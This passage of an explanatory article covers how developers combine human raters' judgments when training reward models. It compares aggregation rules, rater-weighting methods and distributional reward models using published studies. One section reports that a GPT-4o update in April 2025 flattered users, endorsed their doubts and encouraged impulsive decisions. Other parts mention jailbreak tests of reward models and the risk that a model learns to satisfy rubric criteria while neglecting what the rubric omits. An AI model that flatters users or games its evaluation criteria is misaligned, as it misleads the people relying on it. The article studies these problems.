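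Mukherjee and colleagues also found that MaxMin-RLHF serves small groups badly. In a simulated test with film reviews, a minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it came close to parity with the majority. When a group supplies few comparisons, the method can't estimate that group's reward accurately, so it optimizes for a partly wrong estimate of the group's preferences. SharedRep-RLHF instead uses everyone's data to learn which qualities people care about, and each group's own data only to learn how much weight that group gives them.

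When the minority supplied 1% of the film-review data, sharing data raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for a model trained on the true rewards. On math problems, SharedRep-RLHF did much better than MaxMin-RLHF with a 5% minority (0.288 against 0.137) but slightly worse with a 20% minority (0.270 against 0.296). Sharing data helps a small group most when its preferences overlap with other people's, and may do little for a group that alone notices a particular kind of flaw.

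Other researchers have made the rule adjustable. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) describes a family of rules that runs from the average to the minimum as one parameter changes, and *Projection Optimization* (2025) obtains max-min as the extreme case of a similar family. A common formula of this kind is the power mean. For two groups with rewards of 4 and 1, it is

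((4^p + 1^p) / 2)^(1/p)

This gives 2.5, the ordinary average, for p = 1 and 1.6 for p = −1. The result approaches the minimum of 1 as p falls further. A developer can therefore give extra weight to the worst-off group without ignoring everyone else. The rewards must still be comparable.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the population values three responses at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooling everyone's comparisons produces a three-way tie. If the developer keeps the groups separate and must pick one response, the max-min rule selects the second, a compromise that both groups value at 0.5. But a model that alternates between the two extremes would also give each group an average of 0.5, so the rule doesn't guarantee a compromise when responses can vary. The example also assumes that both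 groups use the same scale from 0 to 1. Zhong and colleagues take the groups and their weights as given, and note that such methods don't always give people a reason to report their preferences honestly. Raters who know that the least satisfied group gets its way could gain by exaggerating their dissatisfaction.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed an alternative that compares each group's result with the best that group could have achieved. Their method tailors its responses to the groups each user belongs to. It extends Gölz and colleagues' guarantee about average utility to every group at once, even when groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got about 93% of its best achievable average utility, compared with 78% under Nash Learning from Human Feedback.

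With this approach, one group's low tolerance threshold needn't determine what everyone else sees. But the developer has to know which groups a user belongs to. The guarantee also assumes that everyone's utilities lie on a scale from 0 to 1 and that everyone is equally consistent in their choices, so it still needs a common scale.

### Combining every group's objections

Some safety datasets already use a form of the max-sensitivity rule. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States judged 350 conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each person answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" made that person's overall verdict "unsafe".

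This rule combines one rater's answers and doesn't give that rater a veto over other raters, but it can still magnify mistakes. If a rater had a 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, independently of the rest, the rule would turn that rater's answers into an "unsafe" verdict for 28% of safe conversations.

The crowd nonetheless objected less often than Google's safety experts. After the researchers removed 19 people for careless work, about 33% of the remaining verdicts were "unsafe". The majority's verdict differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" on 30% of all conversations, while the reverse happened on 4%. If the experts are right, a majority vote misses many unsafe replies. But labeling a conversation unsafe whenever any of the 104 remaining raters objects would flag too many. Even if each rater had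 only a 3% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, at least one would object 96% of the time.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the DICES ratings to work out the implicit rules that raters follow. They listed conversation features, such as a false claim or a change of subject, and searched for combinations that predicted a rater's verdict. The resulting model classifies a conversation as safe unless it contains at least one of these combinations. In an earlier test, the researchers told one AI rater to accept content about weapons and another to accept content about drugs, and the method recovered the difference.

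They then fitted such a model to each demographic group's majority verdict and compared it with one fitted to the overall majority verdict. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A dataset that kept only the overall majority label would lose these differences.

Comparing groups also revealed disagreements over specific conversations. In one, a user insisted that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot responded warmly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider the chatbot's reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues caution that such patterns can't predict an individual's judgment and don't show that group membership causes the difference.

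The researchers propose adding the rules found only in underrepresented groups to the majority's policy, so that it covers responses that any group considers harmful. These rules can add objections but not remove them, so each new group can only make the combined policy stricter. If some rules reflect chance patterns in 350 conversations, adding groups will also add mistaken rules, just as adding raters adds mistaken objections under the any-objection rule.

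Some objections also came from misunderstandings. Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the instructions didn't clearly address. If a developer copied all of these rules into the policy, it would reject sound replies because raters had misread the task. But a written rule lets a developer see what triggered the objection, which a bare "unsafe" label does not, and examine it before deciding whether to adopt the rule.

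## Giving expert raters more weight

The max-sensitivity rule gives every rater an equal veto, regardless of accuracy. A developer who knows each rater's accuracy can instead give the accurate ones more weight without letting any one person decide alone. Finding the best weights then takes only a short calculation. But accuracy is hard to measure, because the usual methods can penalize raters who notice what others miss.

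### The log-odds rule

Suppose a response is equally likely to be flawed or sound, and each rater independently gives the right verdict with probability p. By Bayes' theorem, a verdict of "flawed" multiplies the odds of a flaw by p/(1 − p), and a verdict of "sound" divides them by the same amount. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each verdict adds or subtracts

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

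The panel should call the response flawed if the total is above zero. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other way of combining the verdicts is right more often.

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time has 0.41, and one who guesses has 0. The 90% rater therefore outweighs five 60% raters (2.03 in total) but not six (2.43). Six such raters seldom all agree, though, and a majority vote needs about 40 of them to be right as often as one 90% rater.

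Weaker raters can still help. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) considers two people who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, worse than letting one of the 90% raters decide. The log-odds weights raise this to 92.7%, because the two best raters decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

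A small change in one rater's accuracy can change who decides. If three raters are right 70%, 60% and 55% of the time, the first should decide alone, because the other two raters' combined weight is less than the first rater's. If the 55% rater improves to 65%, a simple majority vote becomes the best rule. But each rater's weight depends only on that rater's accuracy, so a developer can calculate it once and use it on any panel.

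A single accuracy figure leaves out the rater's tolerance threshold. If the developer knows the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, an objection should add ln(H/F) and a lack of objection should add ln((1 − H)/(1 − F)), which is negative for any rater better than chance. The three raters from the signal detection example then get these weights:

| Rater | Objection | No objection |
|---|---|---|
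| Lenient | 0.92 | −0.47 |
| Strict | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| Discerning | 2.77 | −1.56 |

The strict rater's objections are weak evidence of a flaw, because this rater objects to half of all sound responses, but their decision to let a response pass is more informative. The reverse is true of the lenient rater. If only one response in ten is flawed, the total starts at ln(1/9) = −2.20 instead of zero. One objection from the discerning rater outweighs that starting value, but one from the strict rater does not.

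### Measuring accuracy with a test

The simplest way to estimate raters' accuracy is to give them some responses with known answers. But a short test can produce absurd weights. A rater who gets ten out of ten has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore infinite weight.

Berend and Kontorovich show that no single rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies, but that a developer who starts with a prior belief about them does have a best rule. If every accuracy seems equally likely beforehand, a rater with k right answers out of m gets a weight of ln((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)). A rater who gets 98 out of 100 right then has more weight (3.50) than one who gets 10 out of 10 (2.40), because the longer test is better evidence.

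They also analyze a more cautious rule for very short tests, which weights each rater by their estimated accuracy minus one half. This rule can't take full advantage of one outstanding rater. Someone who is right 99% of the time would count about five times as much as someone who is right 60% of the time, compared with 11 times under the log-odds rule.

Even after 100 test responses, a rater's weight is still quite uncertain. A rater who gets 90 right has an estimated weight of 2.20, plus or minus about 0.65.

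### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Most preference datasets have no answer key. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and the raters' accuracy together. It starts with a guess about each response, such as the share of raters who called it flawed. It then tabulates how often each rater objected to responses that seem flawed and to those that seem sound. It uses these tables to recalculate the probability that each response is flawed, giving more weight to raters whose objections better separate the two groups. It then updates the tables with the new probabilities and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

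Huang and colleagues applied this method to pairwise choices. Each rater's table has three rows and three columns, because the true answer and the rater's answer can each be "A", "B" or "tie". A rater's reliability is their average probability of answering correctly across the three possible true answers. They discarded pairs whose most likely true answer was a tie, and gave the remaining pairs more weight in training when reliable raters agreed about them.

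On MultiPref, the dataset with two experts and two crowdworkers per item, the share of ties rose from 12% under ordinary voting to 29%. A Llama model trained on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimization won 46.6% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, up from 43.7% with ordinary labels. A Qwen model fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, but most other combinations of model, training method and benchmark improved.

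The Dawid–Skene method needs several labels per item, which many datasets don't have. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid this requirement by estimating reliability while they train the language model. For a question with K possible answers, they assume that rater i gives the answer y with probability

β_i × P(y) + (1 − β_i) / K

Here P(y) is the probability that the language model gives to y, and β_i is rater i's reliability. A rater with β = 1 answers as the model predicts, and one with β = 0 guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and every β together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Besides the labels, this requires only a record of who gave each one.

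One test of REALM used labels for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, with one label per comment. The labels came from the 150 raters who agreed least with a reference label and the 150 who agreed most. Accuracy rose from 84.7% with ordinary training to 92.4% with REALM. As expected, the method made almost no difference on a dataset of emotion labels from trained raters of similar quality.

### When agreement passes for accuracy

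All of these methods infer a rater's reliability from how well their labels agree with other raters' labels, or with a model trained on the labels, so they can underrate a discerning minority. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 responses, 100 have a subtle flaw that only three of ten raters can see. Those three object to 90% of the flawed responses. The other seven object to only 5% of the flawed responses, and all ten wrongly object to 5% of the sound ones.

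A majority vote labels practically every response sound. If the developer treats the majority's verdict as correct, the raters with the better judgment look worse:

| | Three who can see the flaw | Seven who can't |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 94.5% | 86.0% |
| Agreement with the majority | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| Weight based on true accuracy | 2.84 | 1.82 |
| Weight based on agreement | 1.86 | 2.94 |

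Knowing the true accuracies would not be enough either, because when only the three object, the seven still outvote them by 12.7 to 8.5. The seven's accuracy comes mostly from ordinary responses, so it doesn't measure how well they detect this flaw.

Weighting objections and non-objections separately solves the problem. Each of the three objections adds ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. The seven who don't object add nothing, because they are equally likely to let flawed and sound responses pass. Subtracting 2.20 because flaws are rare leaves 6.47, which corresponds to a 99.8% chance that the response is flawed.

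The Dawid–Skene method can sometimes find these weights without an answer key. Each of the three raters objects to 13.5% of all responses, so if their objections were unrelated, all three would object to the same response about 2.5 times in 1,000. Here they do so about 73 times in 1,000. Under the method's model, this much agreement can be explained only if those responses have something in common. If the method starts from the share of raters who objected to each response instead of the majority's verdict, its estimates can therefore show that the three are detecting a real difference.

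The method is less likely to succeed if the other seven raters also share a habit, such as objecting to blunt but sound answers. It looks for a single hidden property, and bluntness would explain the behavior of seven raters while the subtle flaw would explain the behavior of three. The method would probably treat bluntness as the flaw and the three raters' objections as noise.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested what happens when one reliable rater is outnumbered. They simulated one rater who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time, and had all three answer every question in a four-option science quiz. A model trained on the majority's answers scored 43.0%. With Dawid–Skene labels it scored 19.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the method gave the unreliable raters more weight. A model trained with REALM scored 56.6%. REALM could probably identify the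 reliable rater because the language model already contained some knowledge relevant to the questions, and because random mistakes form no pattern for it to learn.

A rater with a blind spot makes mistakes that follow a pattern. When the researchers made each simulated rater's mistakes predictable, REALM's average advantage over ordinary training fell from 17 to 5 percentage points for the largest model. Each rater still had a different pattern of mistakes, so the test doesn't cover seven people who all overlook the same thing.

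REALM also discounts surprising labels. It multiplies the effect a label would have on the language model in ordinary training by the share of the label's predicted probability that comes from the model rather than from guessing. For a yes/no flag from a rater with β = 0.8, this factor is 0.88 if the model already gave the label a 90% chance, but 0.29 if the model gave it a 5% chance. A rater who spots something new therefore has the least influence at first. Reliability is also hardest to estimate on two-option questions, which include flags and pairwise choices without ties. On one two-option quiz, REALM gave a rater who was right 90% of the time a reliability of only 0.28.

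Huang and colleagues' method has a related effect. If ten equally reliable raters split seven to three on a pair, that pair gets about 63% of the training weight of a unanimous one. This limits the damage when the seven are wrong, but the model still learns their answer.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what accuracy means. Shapley and Grofman suggest three ways to define it: a track record on questions with known answers, raters' assessments of each other, or agreement with the majority choice of an infinitely large population. The second works only if raters can recognize better judgment than their own. Under the third, a rater who notices a flaw that most people would miss counts as wrong.

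### Would a dissenter's labels be reversed?

Some methods go beyond ignoring raters who disagree. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater a trust value α that can be negative. The probability that a rater picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(r_A − r_B)))

With α = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. With α near 0 the rater's choices hardly affect the reward, and with a negative α the method treats every choice as evidence that the other option is better. A negative α makes sense for a saboteur, because someone who reliably picks the worse option provides as much information as someone who reliably picks the better one.

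But the raters' choices alone aren't enough to identify the saboteur, because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust and all rewards at zero, so the larger group determines the initial direction, and later training reinforces it. In simulations with three reliable raters and one who always preferred the worse option, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three who always preferred the worse option, it was right in none of the runs, and it reversed the reliable rater's labels.

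Whether this would happen to a discerning minority depends on how often they disagree with other raters. Suppose a discerning rater agrees with the learned reward on 90% of ordinary pairs but only 5% of pairs in which one response is condescending. If the reward gaps are equally large in both kinds of pair, the trust value becomes negative once condescending pairs make up more than about 47% of the data. The rater would keep a positive but reduced trust value in a general dataset, but the method would probably reverse the rater's labels in a dataset collected to study condescension.

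The simulations support the first half of this answer. When a rater opposed the true reward at random a quarter or half of the time, the method reduced that rater's trust value to near or slightly above zero and did not reverse the labels. But a discerning rater disagrees on one kind of response rather than at random, and a single trust value can't represent that the rater is worth following on condescension in particular. Hosseini and colleagues also tested their method on simulated robots, not language models.

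### Known answers, planted flaws and separate subjects

A developer can avoid this circularity by including some responses whose correct ratings are known independently of the raters. It can test raters on factual errors by using questions with documented answers, and on flaws such as condescension by adding a condescending remark to a sound response. Raters who object to the altered version but not to the original have shown that they can detect the flaw.

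The test items also help the automatic methods. If the developer sets the answers to these items, the Dawid–Skene method can start from those answers instead of the majority's opinion, and a method with negative trust values can use them to determine which direction is right. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using such outside reference points in future work.

Planted flaws only test for problems somebody has already thought of. They may also be easier to spot than natural ones, particularly if the raters know they are being tested. One way to find new kinds of flaw is to ask dissenting raters what they objected to, then plant examples of those flaws and see who else notices.

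Accuracy should also be measured separately for each subject. A physician may be excellent at finding medical errors but no better than anyone else at noticing condescension. REALM can estimate a separate reliability for each rater on each task. In one simulation, each of three raters was reliable on only one of three sets of questions. The largest model scored 61.4% when trained with separate reliabilities, 54.9% with ordinary training, and 64.8% when trained on the correct answers.

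The drawback is the amount of testing, since ten subjects with 100 test responses each would require 1,000 judgments from every rater. The subjects also have to be narrow. If condescension is only a small part of a category called "tone", raters who can't detect it may still get a high weight for the whole category.

### Screening as a weight of zero or one

Most developers do this more crudely, by testing candidates and hiring only those who pass. This gives everyone who passes a weight of one and everyone else a weight of zero.

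Ouyang and colleagues describe how OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT. The researchers wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at identifying harmful outputs. Candidates flagged sensitive material, ranked responses by quality and wrote answers to delicate prompts. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers, but they applied these cutoffs flexibly and made the final choice subjectively.

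A strict cutoff would exaggerate small differences. If the labels measured true accuracy, a candidate who scored 74% would deserve a weight of 1.05 and one who scored 76% would deserve 1.15, but the cutoff would give the first no influence. The test also used the researchers' judgment as the answer key, so a candidate who noticed an insult the researchers had missed would have lost marks.

The researchers hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, and they agreed with each other slightly more often (77% against 73%). Screening therefore had little effect on which model people preferred overall. But InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 that most people would have noticed, so the comparison is weak evidence about how screening affects judgments of subtle flaws.

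### How far experts and crowds disagree

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how much the choice between experts and crowdworkers matters, using MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons of responses from six models. To avoid breaking ties within a group, Jha looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups disagreed on 23.6% of these. They chose opposite winners in 9.2%, and in the rest of the disagreements one group chose a winner while the other called it a tie.

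These are probably the easier comparisons, so the groups may disagree more often in the full dataset. Results were similar in a smaller dataset of 246 comparisons from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. The people who built the benchmark and the experts they recruited gave different answers 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

This doesn't show that the experts were right. Across the full MultiPref dataset, the two experts who judged an item gave different answers 50.1% of the time, so replacing the crowd with a single expert would often replace one debatable opinion with another. Any extra weight for experts should be based on their test performance rather than their title.

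Jha had three open models judge a sample of the comparisons. All three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. This may be because developers train such models mostly on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha had no data to test this. A developer who uses an AI judge to decide which human raters are reliable could therefore favor the crowd without intending to.

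Despite these disagreements, experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order. Averaging each model's score over thousands of comparisons cancels out much of the disagreement. The result also depended on how far apart the models' scores were. Jha estimates that switching from one group to the other has a 28% chance of changing the order of at least two models in a list of six, an 86% chance in a list of ten and a more than 99.9% chance in a list of twenty. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so a stable ranking is no evidence that training would turn out the same with either group. Jha expects the choice of raters to affect training but did not train any reward models.

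Experts and general readers can also differ over literary prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages by trained writers with AI imitations of well-known authors. When the AI models were only prompted, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, but general readers did not. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the experts came to prefer the AI's passages too. They had evidently noticed weaknesses that better training could remove, rather than having a fixed dislike of AI writing. Ratings from general readers alone would have given a developer less reason to remove those weaknesses.

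### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company overruled its expert testers when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that users sometimes favor more agreeable answers.

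Before OpenAI released the model, it generally did well on automatic tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no specific test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results, and it released the model. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

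OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and said the testers had noticed a problem that its other measures missed. More user ratings would not have helped, because ratings provide little evidence against flattery if it makes people more likely to give a thumbs-up. The testers could not name the problem, so a form that asked only about known flaws could also have missed it. OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on testers' impressions, even when other results look good.

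But this is only one case, and OpenAI wrote about it because the release went badly. The account doesn't include how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. Without that false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate how much weight such a vague feeling deserves.

### Writing expertise into a rubric

A developer can ask experts to write a rubric listing what a good response should contain, instead of giving their verdicts more weight. Other people or an AI model can then check responses against it. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for responses to 5,000 conversations about health, such as including a particular warning. Each criterion adds or subtracts a set number of points, and an AI model decides which ones a response meets.

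A rubric lets a few experts influence many more judgments than they could make themselves. It also makes their objections explicit, so other experts can challenge a criterion that reflects only one author's taste. In the ten-rater example, the other seven raters would know what to look for if the rubric deducted points for talking down to the user.

But the person or model applying the rubric still has to recognize the flaw. Experts may also notice things they can't put into words, as OpenAI's testers did. In the legal grading review mentioned earlier, attorneys did much worse with a rubric than with direct comparisons, though an AI judge did about as well either way. Training can also teach a model to satisfy the listed criteria while neglecting qualities the rubric omits.

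### When a panel's house style becomes the target

The main danger of relying on a few experts is that they share tastes as well as knowledge. Experts who had the same training or worked from the same manual may all prefer short sentences or a particular way of hedging. If the other raters are indifferent, even a slight preference shared by the experts decides which response gets the higher reward.

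Training can then magnify the panel's taste. Suppose two styles are equally likely at first, and the panel's taste makes the reward for one of them 0.5 higher. With the drift penalty of 0.25 from an earlier example, the trained model would use the favored style 88% of the time.

Log-odds weights make this worse if the developer treats the experts as independent. Three experts who are each right 90% of the time have a combined weight of 6.6, enough to outweigh sixteen independent raters who are right 60% of the time. If the three always give the same answer, they provide only one opinion, which should outweigh just five of those raters. Shapley and Grofman recommend treating such a group as a single voter, with a weight based on how often the group is right.

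When experts' errors partly overlap, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* calculates the effective number of independent judges with the same formula used earlier for AI panels. At a correlation of 0.5, three experts are worth 1.5 independent ones, 40 are worth 1.95, and no number would be worth more than two. Hiring people with different backgrounds would help more than hiring more people with the same background.

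Ouyang and colleagues looked for this problem in InstructGPT. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by new raters, so they had learned only a few tastes specific to particular raters. But all the raters had passed the same screening test, so the experiment couldn't detect a taste that the test had selected for.

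A developer can check whether an expert preference is just a matter of taste by showing raters from outside the panel pairs of responses that differ only in style. If the outsiders have no preference and the experts can't identify any harm from the difference, the experts' ratings of it shouldn't get extra weight. A physician who is very good at spotting dangerous doses can then have a high weight for medical errors and an ordinary one for sentence length.

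## Reward models that keep the spread of judgments

Weighting experts still reduces the raters' judgments of each response to one label or score, so the developer has to decide how much each rater counts before training the reward model. A distributional reward model lets the developer decide after training. For response B in the ten-rater example, it would ideally predict that 70% of raters give a 5 and 30% give a 2, so the developer would know about the objections when deciding what to do about them.

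### Bell curves and bins

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced two such models in 2023 under the name distributional preference learning. The simpler one predicts two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats raters' scores as a bell curve with that center and width. It learns from ordinary pairwise choices and doesn't need to know who made them. When a rater prefers response a to response b, the loss is

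−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

The Φ term is the predicted probability that a score drawn from a's curve beats one drawn from b's. Choices can reveal a spread because a divisive response loses to weaker opponents and beats stronger ones more often than a consistent response with the same mean. Suppose two responses both have a mean of 4, but one has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other 1.5. Against an opponent with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the first wins 92% of the time and the second 74%. Against an opponent with a mean of 5 and the same standard deviation of 0.5, they win 8% and 26% of the time.

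But a single bell curve fits the ten raters' scores poorly. Response B's scores have a mean of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 1.37. The table compares the actual scores with a bell curve that has the same mean and standard deviation, rounded to whole scores.

| | 2 or lower | 3 or 4 | 5 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual scores | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Bell curve | 12% | 49% | 39% |

The curve peaks near 4, a score that nobody gave B, and makes low scores look less than half as common as they are.

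The second design divides the scale into bins and predicts the probability of each. It can put 30% on a score of 2, 70% on a score of 5 and nothing in between. If raters gave individual scores, the developer can train the model on the share of raters who gave each score, as with soft labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained their model on pairwise choices instead. Their loss adds up the probabilities of all pairs of bins in which the chosen response is in the higher bin, adds half the probability of a tie, and takes the negative logarithm of the total.

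*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds a label of good, normal or bad to some responses in the preference pairs. The paper shows that training on pairs alone pushes chosen responses towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom. The labels keep each response in the part of the scale that matches its quality. They improved average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points.

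### Several reward functions and diffusion models

Another design uses several ordinary reward functions, each with a weight. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes choosing the functions and weights so that, for any two responses, the functions that prefer the first have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. If each of the ten raters votes once for the response they scored higher, a function that ranks B first would need a weight of 0.7 and one that ranks A first a weight of 0.3. A single function can rank only one response first, so its squared error on this pair is at least 0.3² = 0.09.

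The first function learns to predict soft labels for pairs of responses, each later one learns to predict the remaining error, and the developer recalculates the weights after each addition. On four datasets averaging 3.5 to 10 judgments per pair, sets of two to four functions had lower errors than any single function could achieve. In one of the datasets, the judgments came from AI models.

The newest design, from *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), adapts the diffusion method behind many image generators. It starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a language model's representation of the response, until a score remains. Different starting noise can lead to different scores, so 32 runs give a spread. For response B, the scores should cluster around 2 and 5. The design does not limit the number of clusters or fix their positions in advance.

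The researchers trained one version on 569,000 examples rated on up to 19 qualities, and another on 273,000 pairwise choices. The choices came without scores, so they gave each chosen response a target of 0.5 and each rejected one a target of −0.5, and added a Bradley-Terry loss. The distance between two clusters in the second version depends partly on the targets they picked.

### Helpful answers to harmful requests

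Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their reward models on a dataset that combined two kinds of comparison. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half, and the data given to the models didn't label which pairs were which. The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one. They also measured how well each model predicted raters' choices about helpfulness.

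| Reward model | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Bins, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Bins, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

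The 1% quantile is the score that only 1% of the predicted distribution falls below. Ranking responses by it is risk-averse, because a response ranks high only if even the low end of its spread is good. A detailed answer to a harmful request scores well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so its 1% quantile is low.

Predicting a spread didn't help by itself. When both models ranked answers by their mean predicted scores, they preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from ranking answers by the 1% quantile, and it was larger for the model that used bins, probably because the judgments had two peaks.

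This was a favorable test, since half of the data followed one instruction and half the other. Three raters who notice a remark in a few responses would have a much smaller effect on the data. The researchers also only scored existing answers and didn't train a language model on the new rewards.

### How well later models find disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on every rater's label in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their bell-curve model uses more of each label than the 2023 version. It uses the gap between two responses' scores to predict how many raters will call the pair a tie, a slight preference or a strong one. During training, it also accounts for how raters tend to give similar responses similar scores. Their second model predicts the share of raters who will give each score from 1 to 5.

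The researchers tested whether each model could identify the pairs that strongly divided raters. In the table, detection is the probability that the model gives such a pair a higher disagreement score than a pair on which raters agreed, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
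| 2023 bell curve | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New bell curve | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five bins | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The researchers treated a small difference in reward from the Bradley-Terry model as a sign of disagreement, but this worked slightly worse than guessing. Bins detected disagreement best, but still ranked the wrong pair higher about a third of the time.

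Wang and colleagues compared their diffusion model's predictions with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2, where 24% of responses got both low and high ratings for helpfulness. The predicted spreads were off by an average of 0.80 rating points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall spread for every response. The model's predictions had separate peaks for 63% of the responses with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings were all within one point of each other, so a second peak is weak evidence that raters disagree.

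### Why choices don't fix the spread

Multiplying every mean and standard deviation in the bell-curve formula by the same positive number leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A difference of 1 between two means with a combined standard deviation of 1 predicts that the better response wins 84% of the time, and so does a difference of 10 with a combined standard deviation of 10. Pairwise choices therefore can't show whether a predicted standard deviation of 2 is large or small. Adding the same number to every mean also leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

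Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this with two absolute questions about each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose the two answers correspond to thresholds t_1 and t_2 on the reward scale, and shares q_1 and q_2 of judgments put the response above them. Then

σ = (t_2 − t_1) / (z(q_1) − z(q_2))

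μ = t_1 + σ × z(q_1)

If 90% of judgments pass a threshold of −1 and 30% pass a threshold of 1, then z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.30) is −0.52. The standard deviation is 2 / (1.28 + 0.52) = 1.11, and the mean is −1 + 1.11 × 1.28 = 0.42.

This remedy works only if a bell curve fits the judgments. If the thresholds for response B were 2.5 and 4.5, the same 70% of raters would pass both, and the formula for σ would divide by zero. If raters gave absolute scores, bins would avoid this problem, but the scores would also reflect each rater's scoring habits.

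Preference datasets rarely include answers to such absolute questions, so Fang and colleagues generated them with other AI models. They scored each response with a Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek language model, then set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. The generated answers therefore reflect the scoring model's tolerance. If DeepSeek doesn't lower its scores for condescension, response B will pass both thresholds, whatever the three raters thought of it.

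Each response also gets only one fixed verdict per threshold. The spread these labels determine therefore reflects how hard it is to predict the other model's verdict, and only the soft labels for pairs reflect human disagreement. A developer could avoid both problems by asking several human raters the two questions.

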